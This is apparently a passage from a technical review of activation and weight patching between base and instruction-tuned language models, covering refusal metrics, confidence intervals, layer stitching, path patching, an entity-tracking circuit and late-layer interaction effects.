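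Studies often combine detectors to save compute. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) patched activations within single vision-language models. They scored each neuron's patch by first-token refusal mass over 250 harmful requests, because generating full answers would have taken a lot of compute. To label the models' ordinary answers, they searched for 17 phrases and had GPT-4o recheck only the answers that seemed to comply. GPT-4o judged every answer in the final evaluation.

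When a base model is compared with its tuned version, the refusal detector's error rate can change along with the behaviour, a problem that most of these checks did not cover. Phrase lists are based on how assistants usually refuse, so they miss refusals that a base model words differently. A hybrid may refuse in either style. Checking the detector by hand on answers from the recipient, the donor and the hybrid would show whether its error rate changes.

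### Refused, unsafe and incoherent

An answer that is not a refusal need not be unsafe. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, scored the same answers to 250 harmless XSTest prompts by phrase matching and with Llama Guard 3, a classifier of harmful content. The models were Gemma 2 9B and three versions that they had tuned from it:

| Model | Phrase matching | Llama Guard 3 |
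|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Preference training | 31.6% | 0.8% |

Refusing a harmless request is unhelpful but safe, so Llama Guard should not flag it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the base model's reversed figures to unusual wording in its refusals, which the phrase list would miss. Since Llama Guard detects harmful content, not refusals, it seems at least as likely that the base model wrote a few things that Llama Guard flagged as harmful.

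Incoherent text makes both tests misleading, because gibberish is neither a refusal nor unsafe. Suppose a tuned model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and a patch leaves 30 refusals, 20 real answers and 50 answers stuck in a loop. The refusal rate has fallen by 60 points, but most of the lost refusals may have turned into loops. Leaving out the loops gives a refusal rate of 30 out of 50, or 60%, and hides the fact that half the answers broke down. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* discarded such outputs before annotation, which is reasonable for testing a detector but would hide the damage in a patching experiment. Publishing all three counts is better. Loos and Eberle did something similar by marking loops separately in their charts. One of their rules flags any answer that ends in a string of up to 40 characters repeated at least five times in a row.

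### How a rate turns a slope into a step

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a patch has no visible effect until it changes which token that is, as in the earlier example of free generation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that discrete scores, which change only when a threshold is crossed, can make an important component look irrelevant, or credit the whole effect to the component that happens to cross the threshold. They prefer continuous scores for exploring and accept discrete ones for confirming a finding.

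Averaging over prompts smooths the step, but the refusal rate is still not linear in the logit difference. Suppose the logit difference between refusing and complying is normally distributed across prompts, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. A patch that adds 1 to the difference on every prompt raises the refusal rate from 2% to 16%, and further additions of 1 raise it to 50%, 84% and 98%. Four equal changes therefore produce gains of 14, 34, 34 and 14 points. Zhou reports the effect of one swap of late layers both as a logit margin and as the share of cases in which the tuned model's token ranked first, so readers can compare the two scales.

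Nguyen and colleagues also used two scores in their patching experiments. They tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with the three methods in the table above. Using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they then patched activations within each resulting checkpoint, not between models. Each patch replaced an activation from the harmful run with its counterpart from the harmless run, which this report calls noising. They measured the effect with a recovery score, taking the harmful run as recipient and the harmless run as donor. The metric was the logit difference between the most probable refusing token and the most probable complying token.

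Nguyen and colleagues identified refusals by matching phrases in the generated answers. For two of the models trained to reason, they first removed the reasoning block, because the refusal came after it. This ordering is also a problem for any score based on the first token, which in such a model may only open the reasoning block.

Layer effects peaked late in every model, but this is weak evidence about where the models compute refusal, because few layers after a late patch could override it. The ranking of individual components differed between training methods, but the rankings were not equally reliable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, rankings correlated at 0.93 for the Gemma model trained with reasoning and only 0.39 for the one trained on preferences.

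### Three patches scored three ways

A small invented example shows how the scores can differ. The vocabulary has three tokens: one that begins a refusal, one that begins a compliant answer, and one that stands for everything else. Patches A, B and C insert activations from the tuned model into the base model.

| Run | Logits (refuse, comply, other) | Probabilities | Logit difference | Recovery score | KL(tuned ‖ run) | Greedy opening |
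|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 2, 0 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 | −2 | 0 | 1.78 | comply |
| Tuned | 3, 0, 0 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| Patch A | 1.5, 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | refuse |
| Patch B | 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.40, 0.44, 0.16 | −0.1 | 0.38 | 0.59 | comply |
| Patch C | 0, 0, 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.91 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.59 | other |

For patch A, the recovery score is (0.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.50, and the divergence is

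0.909 log(0.909/0.547) + 0.045 log(0.045/0.332) + 0.045 log(0.045/0.122) ≈ 0.463 − 0.090 − 0.045 = 0.328

A and B differ by only 0.6 on one logit, and the recovery score and KL show similarly small differences. Under greedy decoding, however, A refuses and B complies. Refusing and complying tie at a logit difference of 0, which corresponds to a recovery score of 0.40, and B falls just short of that. If the model sampled its first token instead, it would open with a refusal 55% of the time under A and 40% under B.

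B and C have nearly the same recovery score, with C slightly ahead, but C's KL divergence from the tuned model is larger than the unpatched base model's. C raised the logit difference by lowering the complying logit from 2 to 0 while the refusing logit stayed the same. The probability of refusing fell from 0.11 to 0.05 because a third token became the most likely. A greedy refusal rate counts both B and C as non-refusals, although B would start to answer the request and C would write something else.

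A is exactly halfway between the two models on every logit, so its recovery score is 0.50, while KL has fallen by 82%. The two figures differ only because of KL's curvature.

The normalized position is also misleading for C. Computed from KL(hybrid ‖ model), it is 0.55 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.41 for C, so C appears closer to the tuned model than B does. Yet C is 1.78 nats from the base model and 2.59 nats from the tuned one.

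### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Main score | Check beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Which components push towards refusal? | Logit difference | Log-probability of each token, to catch damage like patch C |
| Does the hybrid predict text like the donor overall? | KL to the donor, with its direction | KL to the recipient, and a plot by token position |
| Does the hybrid refuse? | Refusal rate on full answers | Counts of real answers and incoherent ones |
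| Are its answers harmful? | A safety classifier or cost model | Refusal rate, since refusing everything is also safe |

Rates require many prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small evaluations and found that the usual interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is too narrow. With 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p and n prompts, with z = 1.96, is

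[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Prompts | 95% interval if half are refusals | 95% interval if none are |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37–63% | 0–7.1% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 0–3.7% |
| 400 | 45–55% | 0–1.0% |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 0–0.4% |

The last column matters because base models often refuse nothing. On 420 harmful prompts, Nguyen and colleagues reported 0.0% unsafe answers for one checkpoint, with a bootstrap interval from 0.0 to 0.0, because resampling a list of zeros can only give zeros. The Wilson interval for the same data extends to 0.9%.

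Patched and unpatched runs normally use the same prompts, so an experimenter can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose a patch raises refusals from 10 to 30 out of 200, with 22 prompts switching to a refusal and 2 switching away from one. The refusal rate rises by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5.8 points if the experimenter treats the runs as separate samples and 4.6 points if they pair the runs by prompt.

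Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so drawing several per prompt adds less information than drawing the same number from different prompts. Loos and Eberle drew 20 answers per prompt and resampled whole prompts, which is right in principle. But their smallest task had only 43 prompts, and Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard errors adjusted for this kind of clustering were unreliable in small samples.

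None of these intervals covers variation between runs of the same model. Nguyen and colleagues ran one Gemma checkpoint twice on 256 harmless prompts, with greedy decoding and the same hardware and software, and 18 answers changed from refusal to compliance, a shift of 7 points in the refusal rate without any patch. Rounding may be part of the cause. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compared one model's outputs with and without its key-value cache. These should be identical but differ slightly in 16-bit arithmetic. Whether the chosen token changed depended on how close the top candidates were, not on the size of the KL divergence. A patched run that recomputes the whole sequence should therefore have an unpatched control that does the same. Repeating the control shows how much the refusal rate can change by chance.

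## Patching a whole layer, a single component or a path

An experimenter can replace everything a model has computed up to some layer, the output of a single attention head, or only the influence that one head has on another. A recovery score of 0.9 means something different in each case, even with the same models, prompts and metric.

### Why a sweep over layers is cumulative

Let D_k and R_k be layer k of the donor and of the recipient. Each takes in the residual stream at every token position and returns an updated version. If e is the donor's set of token embeddings, the donor's state after layer l is

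h_l = D_l(… D_2(D_1(e)))

Patching this state into the recipient at every position gives

output = Out_R(R_L(… R_(l+1)(h_l)))

where L is the number of layers and Out_R is the recipient's final normalization and output head. The recipient's first l layers don't appear in the formula. They ran, but the patch overwrote their result, and the later layers read nothing except the residual stream. The hybrid therefore computes exactly what a stitched model would, with the donor's layers up to l and the recipient's layers after it.

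A sweep repeats this patch after layer 1, layer 2 and so on. It looks like a test of one layer at a time, but the patch after layer 20 includes everything that tuning changed in layers 1 to 20. In an invented example with eight layers, the base model has a logit difference of −2 and the tuned model 3, and the patches go tuned-into-base:

| Patched after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
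|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Change from previous layer | | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The patch after layer 8 has a recovery score of 1, yet layer 8 adds only 0.1. Layers 4 and 5 account for 4.4 of the 5 logits. A layer's contribution is shown by how much the curve rises at that layer, rather than by its height there. The hybrid patched after layer 3 and the one patched after layer 4 both run the donor's layers 1 to 3 and the recipient's layers 5 to 8, so they differ only in which model's layer 4 they run.

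When the patch comes after the last layer, the hybrid differs from the donor only in its final normalization and output head, so it must nearly reproduce the donor's score, whichever layers caused the models' scores to differ. Laubrock used both ends of the layer-by-layer curve to check the code, and d′ came within 0.05 of the corresponding unstitched model's in 15 of 16 cases, with a largest difference of 0.12. *Alignment is Localized* treats the effect of each one-layer swap as that layer's causal contribution. If the swapped states are the full residual stream, as the description suggests, each score instead reflects the combined effect of all layers up to that point.

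In real models, the effect of tuning can also grow over the early layers and then shrink over the later ones. In Laubrock's authorship task, the tuned versions of Apertus's first 8 layers lowered the score by 0.93, and the tuned layers 9 to 32 then raised it by 0.46. Comparing only the two complete models would show a drop of 0.47, about half the drop caused by the early layers.

Where the curve rises also depends on the direction of patching. Suppose a behaviour needs the tuned versions of both layer 5 and layer 20. The tuned-into-base curve rises at layer 20, once both are in place, while the base-into-tuned curve drops at layer 5, once one is missing. If either tuned layer is enough, the rise is at layer 5 and the drop is at layer 20. Laubrock's OLMo 2 results resemble the second case. There, 6 tuned layers produced the full deficit, but removing it took 16 base layers, so tuned layers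 somewhere between 7 and 16 can probably sustain some of it alone. Zhou measured this kind of dependence directly by crossing the lower and upper parts of both models.

### When the patch covers only the last position

The stitching identity fails if the patch covers only the last token position, because later layers still attend to the recipient's states at earlier positions. No stack of donor and recipient layers could produce the resulting hybrid.

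At each layer, the gap between the last-position curve and the full-patch curve shows how much of the difference has yet to reach the last position from earlier ones. That gap can be large. For example, Loos and Eberle transferred most of the German-speaking behaviour by patching every prompt token *except* the last.

The rises in a last-position curve are also harder to interpret. When the patch moves from layer 9 to layer 10, the donor's layer 10 replaces the recipient's at the final position and attends to the donor's earlier positions instead of the recipient's. A rise at layer 10 could therefore mean that tuning changed layer 10, or that information from a changed earlier token reaches the end of the prompt at that layer.

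### Replacing what one component adds

An experimenter can avoid carrying over everything from the lower layers by replacing only what one component adds to the residual stream. A sweep of such patches isn't cumulative, and its last point need not match the donor.

It has a different problem, which doesn't arise when patching between two prompts in one model. Within one model, a component's outputs in the two runs can differ only because its inputs did. Between two models, its weights may differ too. Writing c_D and c_R for the component in each model, and h_D and h_R for the states it reads, the patch changes its output by

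c_D(h_D) − c_R(h_R) = [c_D(h_R) − c_R(h_R)] + [c_D(h_D) − c_D(h_R)]

The first bracket is the effect of the component's changed weights on the recipient's state, and the second is the effect of its changed input. Activation patching measures the response to their sum.

Suppose a component doubles its input both before and after tuning. Its input is 1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned model because tuning changed something earlier. Its outputs are therefore 2 and 6. Copying the 6 into the base model may well produce the largest effect in the sweep, even though the component is identical in both models.

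Running the donor's weights on the recipient's state isolates the first bracket. In the example, the transplanted component receives 1, returns 2, and has no effect. A failed transplant is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a tuned component may work only on tuned inputs. If tuning taught an early layer to mark dangerous requests and a later layer to respond to the mark, transplanting the later layer alone does nothing, because the base model never writes the mark.

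### Weight Patching on instruction following

Sun and colleagues ran both tests on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. They used six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas or including a title. They always patched activations from the instruction-tuned model into the base model.

One study scored patches by their effect on an internal state instead of the output. For each task, the researchers averaged the difference between the tuned model's states with and without the instruction, which gave a direction associated with following that instruction. They chose the layer where adding this direction to the base model best restored the behaviour. The two models' states differed in how similar they were to this direction, and a patch's score was the share of that difference it closed.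 Only six IFEval tasks had a strong enough direction for this method, so the results cover only those six.

This set-up produced the earlier finding about capital letters, in which activation patching picked out middle-layer heads and weight patching picked out early neurons. Sun and colleagues then tested what each group does. Removing a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Removing the neurons that weight patching ranked highest reduced performance further, and restoring them recovered much more. They propose that the early neurons create the signal that an instruction is in force, while the heads collect it and pass it on. On this account, the heads are necessary, but restoring them in a base model recovers little because they have no signal to pass on.

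As further evidence, they traced back from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons that supply them. These neurons overlapped with those from weight patching by 34–37% on average, and by 54–57% for the best-matching head. That is far above chance, given that the model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. However, both measures include the size of each neuron's weight change, so neurons that tuning changed a lot could appear in both lists for that reason alone.

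Sun and colleagues' design favours neurons over heads, because they moved all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights. They left out the key and value weights because several heads can share them. The design also favours ranking components by weights over ranking them by activations. When they restored the top 5% of components by transplanting their weights, the weight-based ranking recovered more instruction following than the activation-based one. This result is useful for merging models, but a ranking made by transplanting weights should do better on a test that also transplants weights.

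Even with those reservations, the practical lesson seems right. An activation sweep alone would have singled out attention heads in the middle of the network and missed much of what tuning had changed.

The neurons were also fairly specific to each task. Restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction, and the lists for different tasks had limited overlap.

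### Transplanting refusal

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) transplanted weights within two pairs of models to try to locate refusal. In the first pair, the "base" model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that had already been post-trained, and the other was RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained version of it. The second pair was the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and a safety fine-tune of its instruction-tuned version.

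They moved either all the attention weights or all the MLP weights from the safer model into the other one, and counted refusals by reading the answers. Each test set contained 30 harmful prompts that the safer model refused and the other answered:

| Pair | Weights moved | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe | Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| RealSafe | MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
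| Llama | Attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

On a larger set of 100 prompts for the RealSafe pair, the MLP transplant produced 61 refusals and the attention transplant 8. The MLP transplant also transferred unwanted caution. The patched model refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts that Zong and colleagues used to test for over-refusal, compared with 2 after the attention transplant. The comparison doesn't adjust for the MLP layers in these architectures having several times as many weights as the attention layers, but a gap of 61 to 8 is hard to attribute to size alone.

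Zong and colleagues also conclude that refusal is concentrated in the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero), about a third of the way up the model. They divided the MLP layers into blocks of four and added blocks one at a time, each time choosing the block that increased refusals the most. They chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches.

The margins behind this result were small. In four of the searches the block won by a single refusal (7 to 6, 10 to 9, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0). In the other two it tied, once with every block at zero, and a secondary count of other safe answers broke the tie. On the larger set it beat layers 20 to 23 by 13 to 11. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, so another run could easily have changed these differences.

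Transplanting attention and MLP weights together, half the network at a time, showed a less consistent effect of depth. In the RealSafe pair, the upper half transferred 44 refusals out of 100 and the lower half 24. In the Llama pair, the lower half transferred 18 out of 30 on TwinPrompt and the upper half none. By the stitching identity, a lower-half transplant differs from a full residual-stream patch at mid-depth only in the weights outside the attention and MLP matrices. An activation-patching sweep would therefore have transferred most of the Llama pair's refusals by the middle of the network, but a much smaller share of the RealSafe pair's.

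The effects of the blocks were also not additive. On TwinPrompt, six RealSafe blocks produced 24 refusals, while all seven produced 19. The larger set showed a similar but smaller drop, from 64 to 61. The small effect of any single block is therefore a poor guide to its effect in combination with others. Zong and colleagues have good evidence that refusal transfers mainly through MLP weights, but weak evidence for one particular depth.

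### Path patching with two models

Component patching shows that a component matters, but not how its effect reaches the output. Imagine three components in order, A, B and C. A writes to the residual stream, B reads it and writes its own result, and C reads both:

- A → C is the direct route, through the residual stream.
- A → B → C is the mediated route.
- C then influences the output.

An ordinary patch of A changes both routes. Path patching changes one of them. For the direct route tuned-into-base, the steps are:

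1. Run the tuned model on the prompt and save A's output.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt and save the outputs of all its components.
3. Run the base model again with the tuned output at A. Freeze B by overwriting it with the value saved in step 2. Let C recompute, and save its new output.
4. Run the base model once more, with its own A and B, and insert C's new output. Let everything after C recompute, and score the result.

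To test the mediated route instead, a researcher can let B recompute from the tuned A, then give C the new B and the base model's A.

Suppose A is 1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned model, B doubles A, and C adds A and B. The base model's C is 1 + 2 = 3.

| Patch | A as C reads it | B | C | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch of A | 3, from the tuned model | 6, recomputed | 9 | +6 |
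| Path A → C | 3, from the tuned model | 2, frozen | 5 | +2 |
| Path A → B → C | 1, from the base model | 6, recomputed | 7 | +4 |

The two paths add up to the total here because every step is linear. Real components seldom oblige.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that this method can tell apart. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and then strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A or its whole layer gives the same result in both circuits. With B frozen, patching A affects the output only in the second.

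Path patching between two models also requires choosing which model's weights to use for C. The steps above recompute C with the base model's weights, which tests whether the untuned C can use the tuned signal. Running the tuned C on the same mixed input would test whether tuning changed how C responds to A's output. The tuned A's output also depends on its inputs from the tuned model, so path patching traces the signal forwards from A but doesn't show where it came from.

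In path patching, which paths count as direct depends on what the experimenter freezes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the method on GPT-2 small, froze the other attention heads but recomputed the MLP layers and normalizations, so a direct path between two heads in that study can pass through any number of MLPs. If the path ends at the final residual stream, the same procedure measures a head's direct effect on the logits.

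Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers f₀ and f₁ and skip connections, this gives

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Changing x₃ alone affects only the path that runs through both layers. Their experiments, all within single models, also show that a simple diagram can leave out important paths. They tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, on a small attention-only model. The paths in that account explained 28% of the behaviour, on a scale where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the induction heads. Adding paths through other heads that attend to their own position raised this to 49%.

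### The number of pairs, and what gradients assume

Llama-7B has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, so patching every head separately takes 1,024 runs per prompt. There are 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair needs two patched runs. With 300 prompts, that comes to about 300 million runs, even without distinguishing between token positions or between a head's queries, keys and values. Testing every longer path is infeasible, because each layer that a signal can either enter or skip doubles the number of paths.

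In path patching, researchers work backwards from the output. They find the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then the heads that most affect those, and so on. Each round takes about as much compute as a sweep over single heads. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream, moving on to components, and saving path patching for the end. This is sensible, though a search that follows the strongest effects can miss components that matter only in combination.

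Gradients offer a much cheaper estimate, usually under the name attribution patching. For a component with outputs a_D and a_R in the two models and a metric m,

change in m ≈ (a_D − a_R) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient comes from the recipient's unpatched run. One run of each model and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. For a path from A to C, the gradient with respect to C's input replaces ∂m/∂a.

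The formula assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from the recipient's value to the donor's. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and returns other inputs unchanged. If its input is −1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned model, the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimated change is zero, but the output actually changes by 3. The estimate is also zero for every component if the metric is KL divergence from the unpatched recipient, because KL is at its minimum there and its slope is zero.

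Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points along the way. With five evenly spaced points, at −0.2, 0.6, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.0, the slopes are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.8, so the estimate is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, which is close to the true value. The method still estimates components one at a time, so it can't find an AND circuit whose parts have no effect when patched alone.

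Sun and colleagues measured how accurately a gradient approximation estimates the effects of weight transplants, where the weight change replaces a_D − a_R. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion one, on three consumer graphics cards. The gradient version took 6 and 28 seconds. It found 80% of the exact method's top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one, and about two thirds of the top 20 heads in each. This is accurate enough to draw up a shortlist, as long as exact patches follow.

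### The entity-tracking study

Prakash and colleagues combined path patching within a model with component patching between models. They gave a model the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, …") and had it complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Guessing at random among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tunes. Vicuna-7B had trained on conversations that users shared from ChatGPT. Goat-7B had trained on arithmetic using LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic with all of its weights free to change. Oddly enough, it was arithmetic that helped with the boxes:

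| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama's circuit only | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The circuit in the third column came from path patching inside Llama alone. Prakash and colleagues made a second version of each of 300 prompts, with random boxes, labels and objects, and patched activations from it along one path at a time. They scored each path by the relative drop in the probability of the right answer. They worked backwards from the logits and found 90 heads in four groups. Removing the heads that contributed less than 1% left 72.

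The groups of heads work in sequence. Structure Reader heads gather information around an earlier mention of the queried box's label. Position Detector heads, at the label in the question, compute the right object's position in the list. Position Transmitter heads carry that position to the last token, and Value Fetcher heads use it to retrieve the object. When Prakash and colleagues copied the position heads' outputs from a prompt about the third box into a run on another prompt, the model produced the third object in the second prompt's list.

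To evaluate the circuit, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output and kept all the MLP layers. The same 72 heads worked in all four models, while random sets of the same size scored almost zero. Repeating the search in Goat and FLoat gave larger circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained Llama's circuit. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism and added heads that do the same jobs.

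The last experiments patched across models, copying head outputs from Goat or FLoat into Llama one group at a time, with the prompt fixed. Patching the Value Fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, and patching the Position Transmitters also improved it substantially.

The donors were the two arithmetic models, Goat and FLoat. Vicuna, the only model trained for chat, was not a donor, and with a lead of one percentage point it had almost nothing to transfer. The study that introduced cross-model activation patching therefore contains no patch between a base model and a chat model. Prakash and colleagues also patched only the heads that served the main function of each group, and only from the donors into Llama. Their result shows that those heads' outputs were sufficient in Llama, but not that Goat and FLoat needed them.

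The Value Fetcher result also doesn't establish that the Value Fetchers themselves changed. These heads come last in the circuit and write the answer almost directly to the output, so their outputs in Goat already include any improvements from Goat's earlier heads and MLPs. Patching them could therefore have closed the whole gap even if their own weights had not changed. Prakash and colleagues say that the gain probably comes both from extra heads and from better encoding in the shared ones. Transplanting Goat's Value Fetcher weights into Llama would help to separate a change in those heads from a change in their inputs.

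### Does fine-tuning only strengthen what is there?

Prakash and colleagues cautioned that one task and three fine-tunes are too few to show whether this is typical. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that Prakash and colleagues' choice of task made their result more likely. Llama could already track entities fairly well, and the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with boxes, so fine-tuning could strengthen a working mechanism and had little reason to build another.

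Wang and colleagues instead trained Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly at, such as arithmetic, number sequences and least common multiples. At each stage of training, they found a circuit by scoring connections with integrated gradients and keeping the highest-scoring 5%. The circuit's components stayed fairly stable, while the connections between them changed two to three times as fast as the components did. They take this to mean that fine-tuning rewires the circuit into a new one.

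Some of that difference arises because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so connections are bound to change more than components. The circuits also come from separate searches in each checkpoint, with no activations passed between models. The objection to the choice of task is stronger than the evidence for rewiring. A base model that can barely do a task may have no finished mechanism for fine-tuning to enhance, and many behaviours people care about in assistants, including reliable refusal, are of this kind.

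*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also changes the account of the mechanism, arguing that models retrieve linked items in other ways besides position. In a lexical mechanism, the model finds the group that contains the queried item and outputs that item's partner. In a reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer directly to the answer token. Fine-tuning could shift the balance between these mechanisms without changing which heads carry them out. Finding the same 72 heads in all four models is therefore good evidence that the models share components, but weaker evidence that those components perform the same functions in the same proportions.

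## Testing whether a late layer's effect depends on earlier tuned layers

Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a network, so a tuned late layer may have its effect only when its input comes from tuned earlier layers. Transplanting that layer into the base model would then have little effect, while removing it from the tuned model would have a large one. In *Instruction Tuning Changes How Upstream State Conditions Late Readout*, Zhou (2026) measured both effects at the same layer boundary in pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

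### Four runs at one boundary

Zhou divides each model about 60% of the way up. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the late layers are the last 13. The residual stream entering them can come from either model, and so can the late layers themselves, which gives four runs on the same text:

| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Base state** | Y(base, base) | Y(base, tuned) |
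| **Tuned state** | Y(tuned, base) | Y(tuned, tuned) |

Y(U, L) is the score when late layers L run on state U, where U and L each come from either the base or the tuned model. The score is the logit of the tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token at the first position where the two models disagree. For example, the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 7B begin their answers to "What causes the seasons?" with the same three tokens, and then the base model picks "axis" and the tuned model picks "tilt", so the score is the logit of "tilt" minus the logit of "axis". All four runs use the same output head. The patch covers every token position, so the two mixed runs are stitched models, in which one model's earlier layers feed the other's late layers.

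The tuned late layers have one effect after base state and another after tuned state:

E_base = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

E_tuned = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

C = E_tuned − E_base

The interaction, C, is zero if swapping in the tuned late layers changes the score by the same amount after the base state as after the tuned state, and positive if the swap adds more after the tuned state. Epidemiologists call the same four-term difference "mediated interaction", which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* traces to work by VanderWeele.

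### Why the two patching directions disagree

The same four scores also give the effect of patching the early state in each direction. Tuned-into-base patching raises the score by Y(tuned, base) − Y(base, base). Base-into-tuned patching lowers it by Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(base, tuned). Subtracting the first from the second gives

Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(base, tuned) − Y(tuned, base) + Y(base, base) = C

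The two directions therefore have equal effects exactly when there is no interaction. When tuning raises the score, an AND circuit produces a positive C and an OR circuit produces a negative C.

Averaged over five model pairs, Zhou found E_base = 0.759 and E_tuned = 2.439, so C = 1.680 logits. The unpatched models were 4.991 logits apart. It follows that patching the tuned model's early state into the base model raises the score by 4.991 − 2.439 = 2.552, and the reverse patch lowers it by 4.991 − 0.759 = 4.232. The recovery scores are 0.51 and 0.85, respectively. An experimenter who patched in only one direction would conclude that the state at this depth carries either half or most of the difference between the models, depending on the direction.

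Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the corresponding result for patching between two prompts in one model: the noising effect minus the denoising effect equals an interaction between the patched component and everything that bypasses it. This interaction can be large. For one attention head in GPT-2 small that copies the right name into the answer, denoising had an effect of 2.575 logits and noising only 0.294. They also prove that the interaction is no larger than a product of how far the component's output moves, how far the bypassing signal moves, and how sharply the later computation curves, so it is zero when the later computation is linear.

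That last condition does not carry over to C, because cross-model patching also changes the late weights. Suppose a late layer multiplies one number in the state by a weight, and tuning raises the number from 1 to 3 and the weight from 1 to 2. The four scores are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so C = 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, which is the change in the weight times the change in the number. C is positive here even though the layer is linear, so a positive C doesn't require late features that switch on only when they receive the tuned state. Tuning may simply have increased the weight on a direction along which it also moved the state.

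Because C is the product of the changes in the number and the weight, it would have been a quarter as large if training had changed each by half as much. A lightly trained model will therefore tend to have a small C regardless of how its layers interact.

### Results in five model pairs

The main experiment used 600 plain-text prompts: 300 conversational, 150 about formatting and 150 about safety.

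| Pair | Gap between unpatched models | C | C as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.36 | 1.25 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.00 | 1.30 | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.94 | 1.46 | 37% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.23 | 1.85 | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.44 | 2.53 | 39% |

C was positive in every pair. The tuned late layers' effect on base state was between 20% and 44% of their effect on tuned state. On a separate set of mostly factual and reasoning prompts, E_base was −1.18 and C was 1.81, so the tuned late layers pushed base state further towards the base model's token but pushed tuned state about 0.6 logits towards the tuned model's.

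The 60% boundary is a convention, and Zhou also tried later boundaries. In the four smaller pairs, treating only the last three layers as "late" kept 52% of the interaction, and treating only the last layer as "late" kept 23%. A good part of the dependence on tuned state therefore involves the last few layers.

Measuring a late MLP layer's effect only in its own model can be misleading. In the tuned models, late MLPs contributed 0.986 logits towards the tuned token, compared with 0.136 from the middle ones. When run on the base model's state, the tuned late MLPs gained only 0.004 logits.

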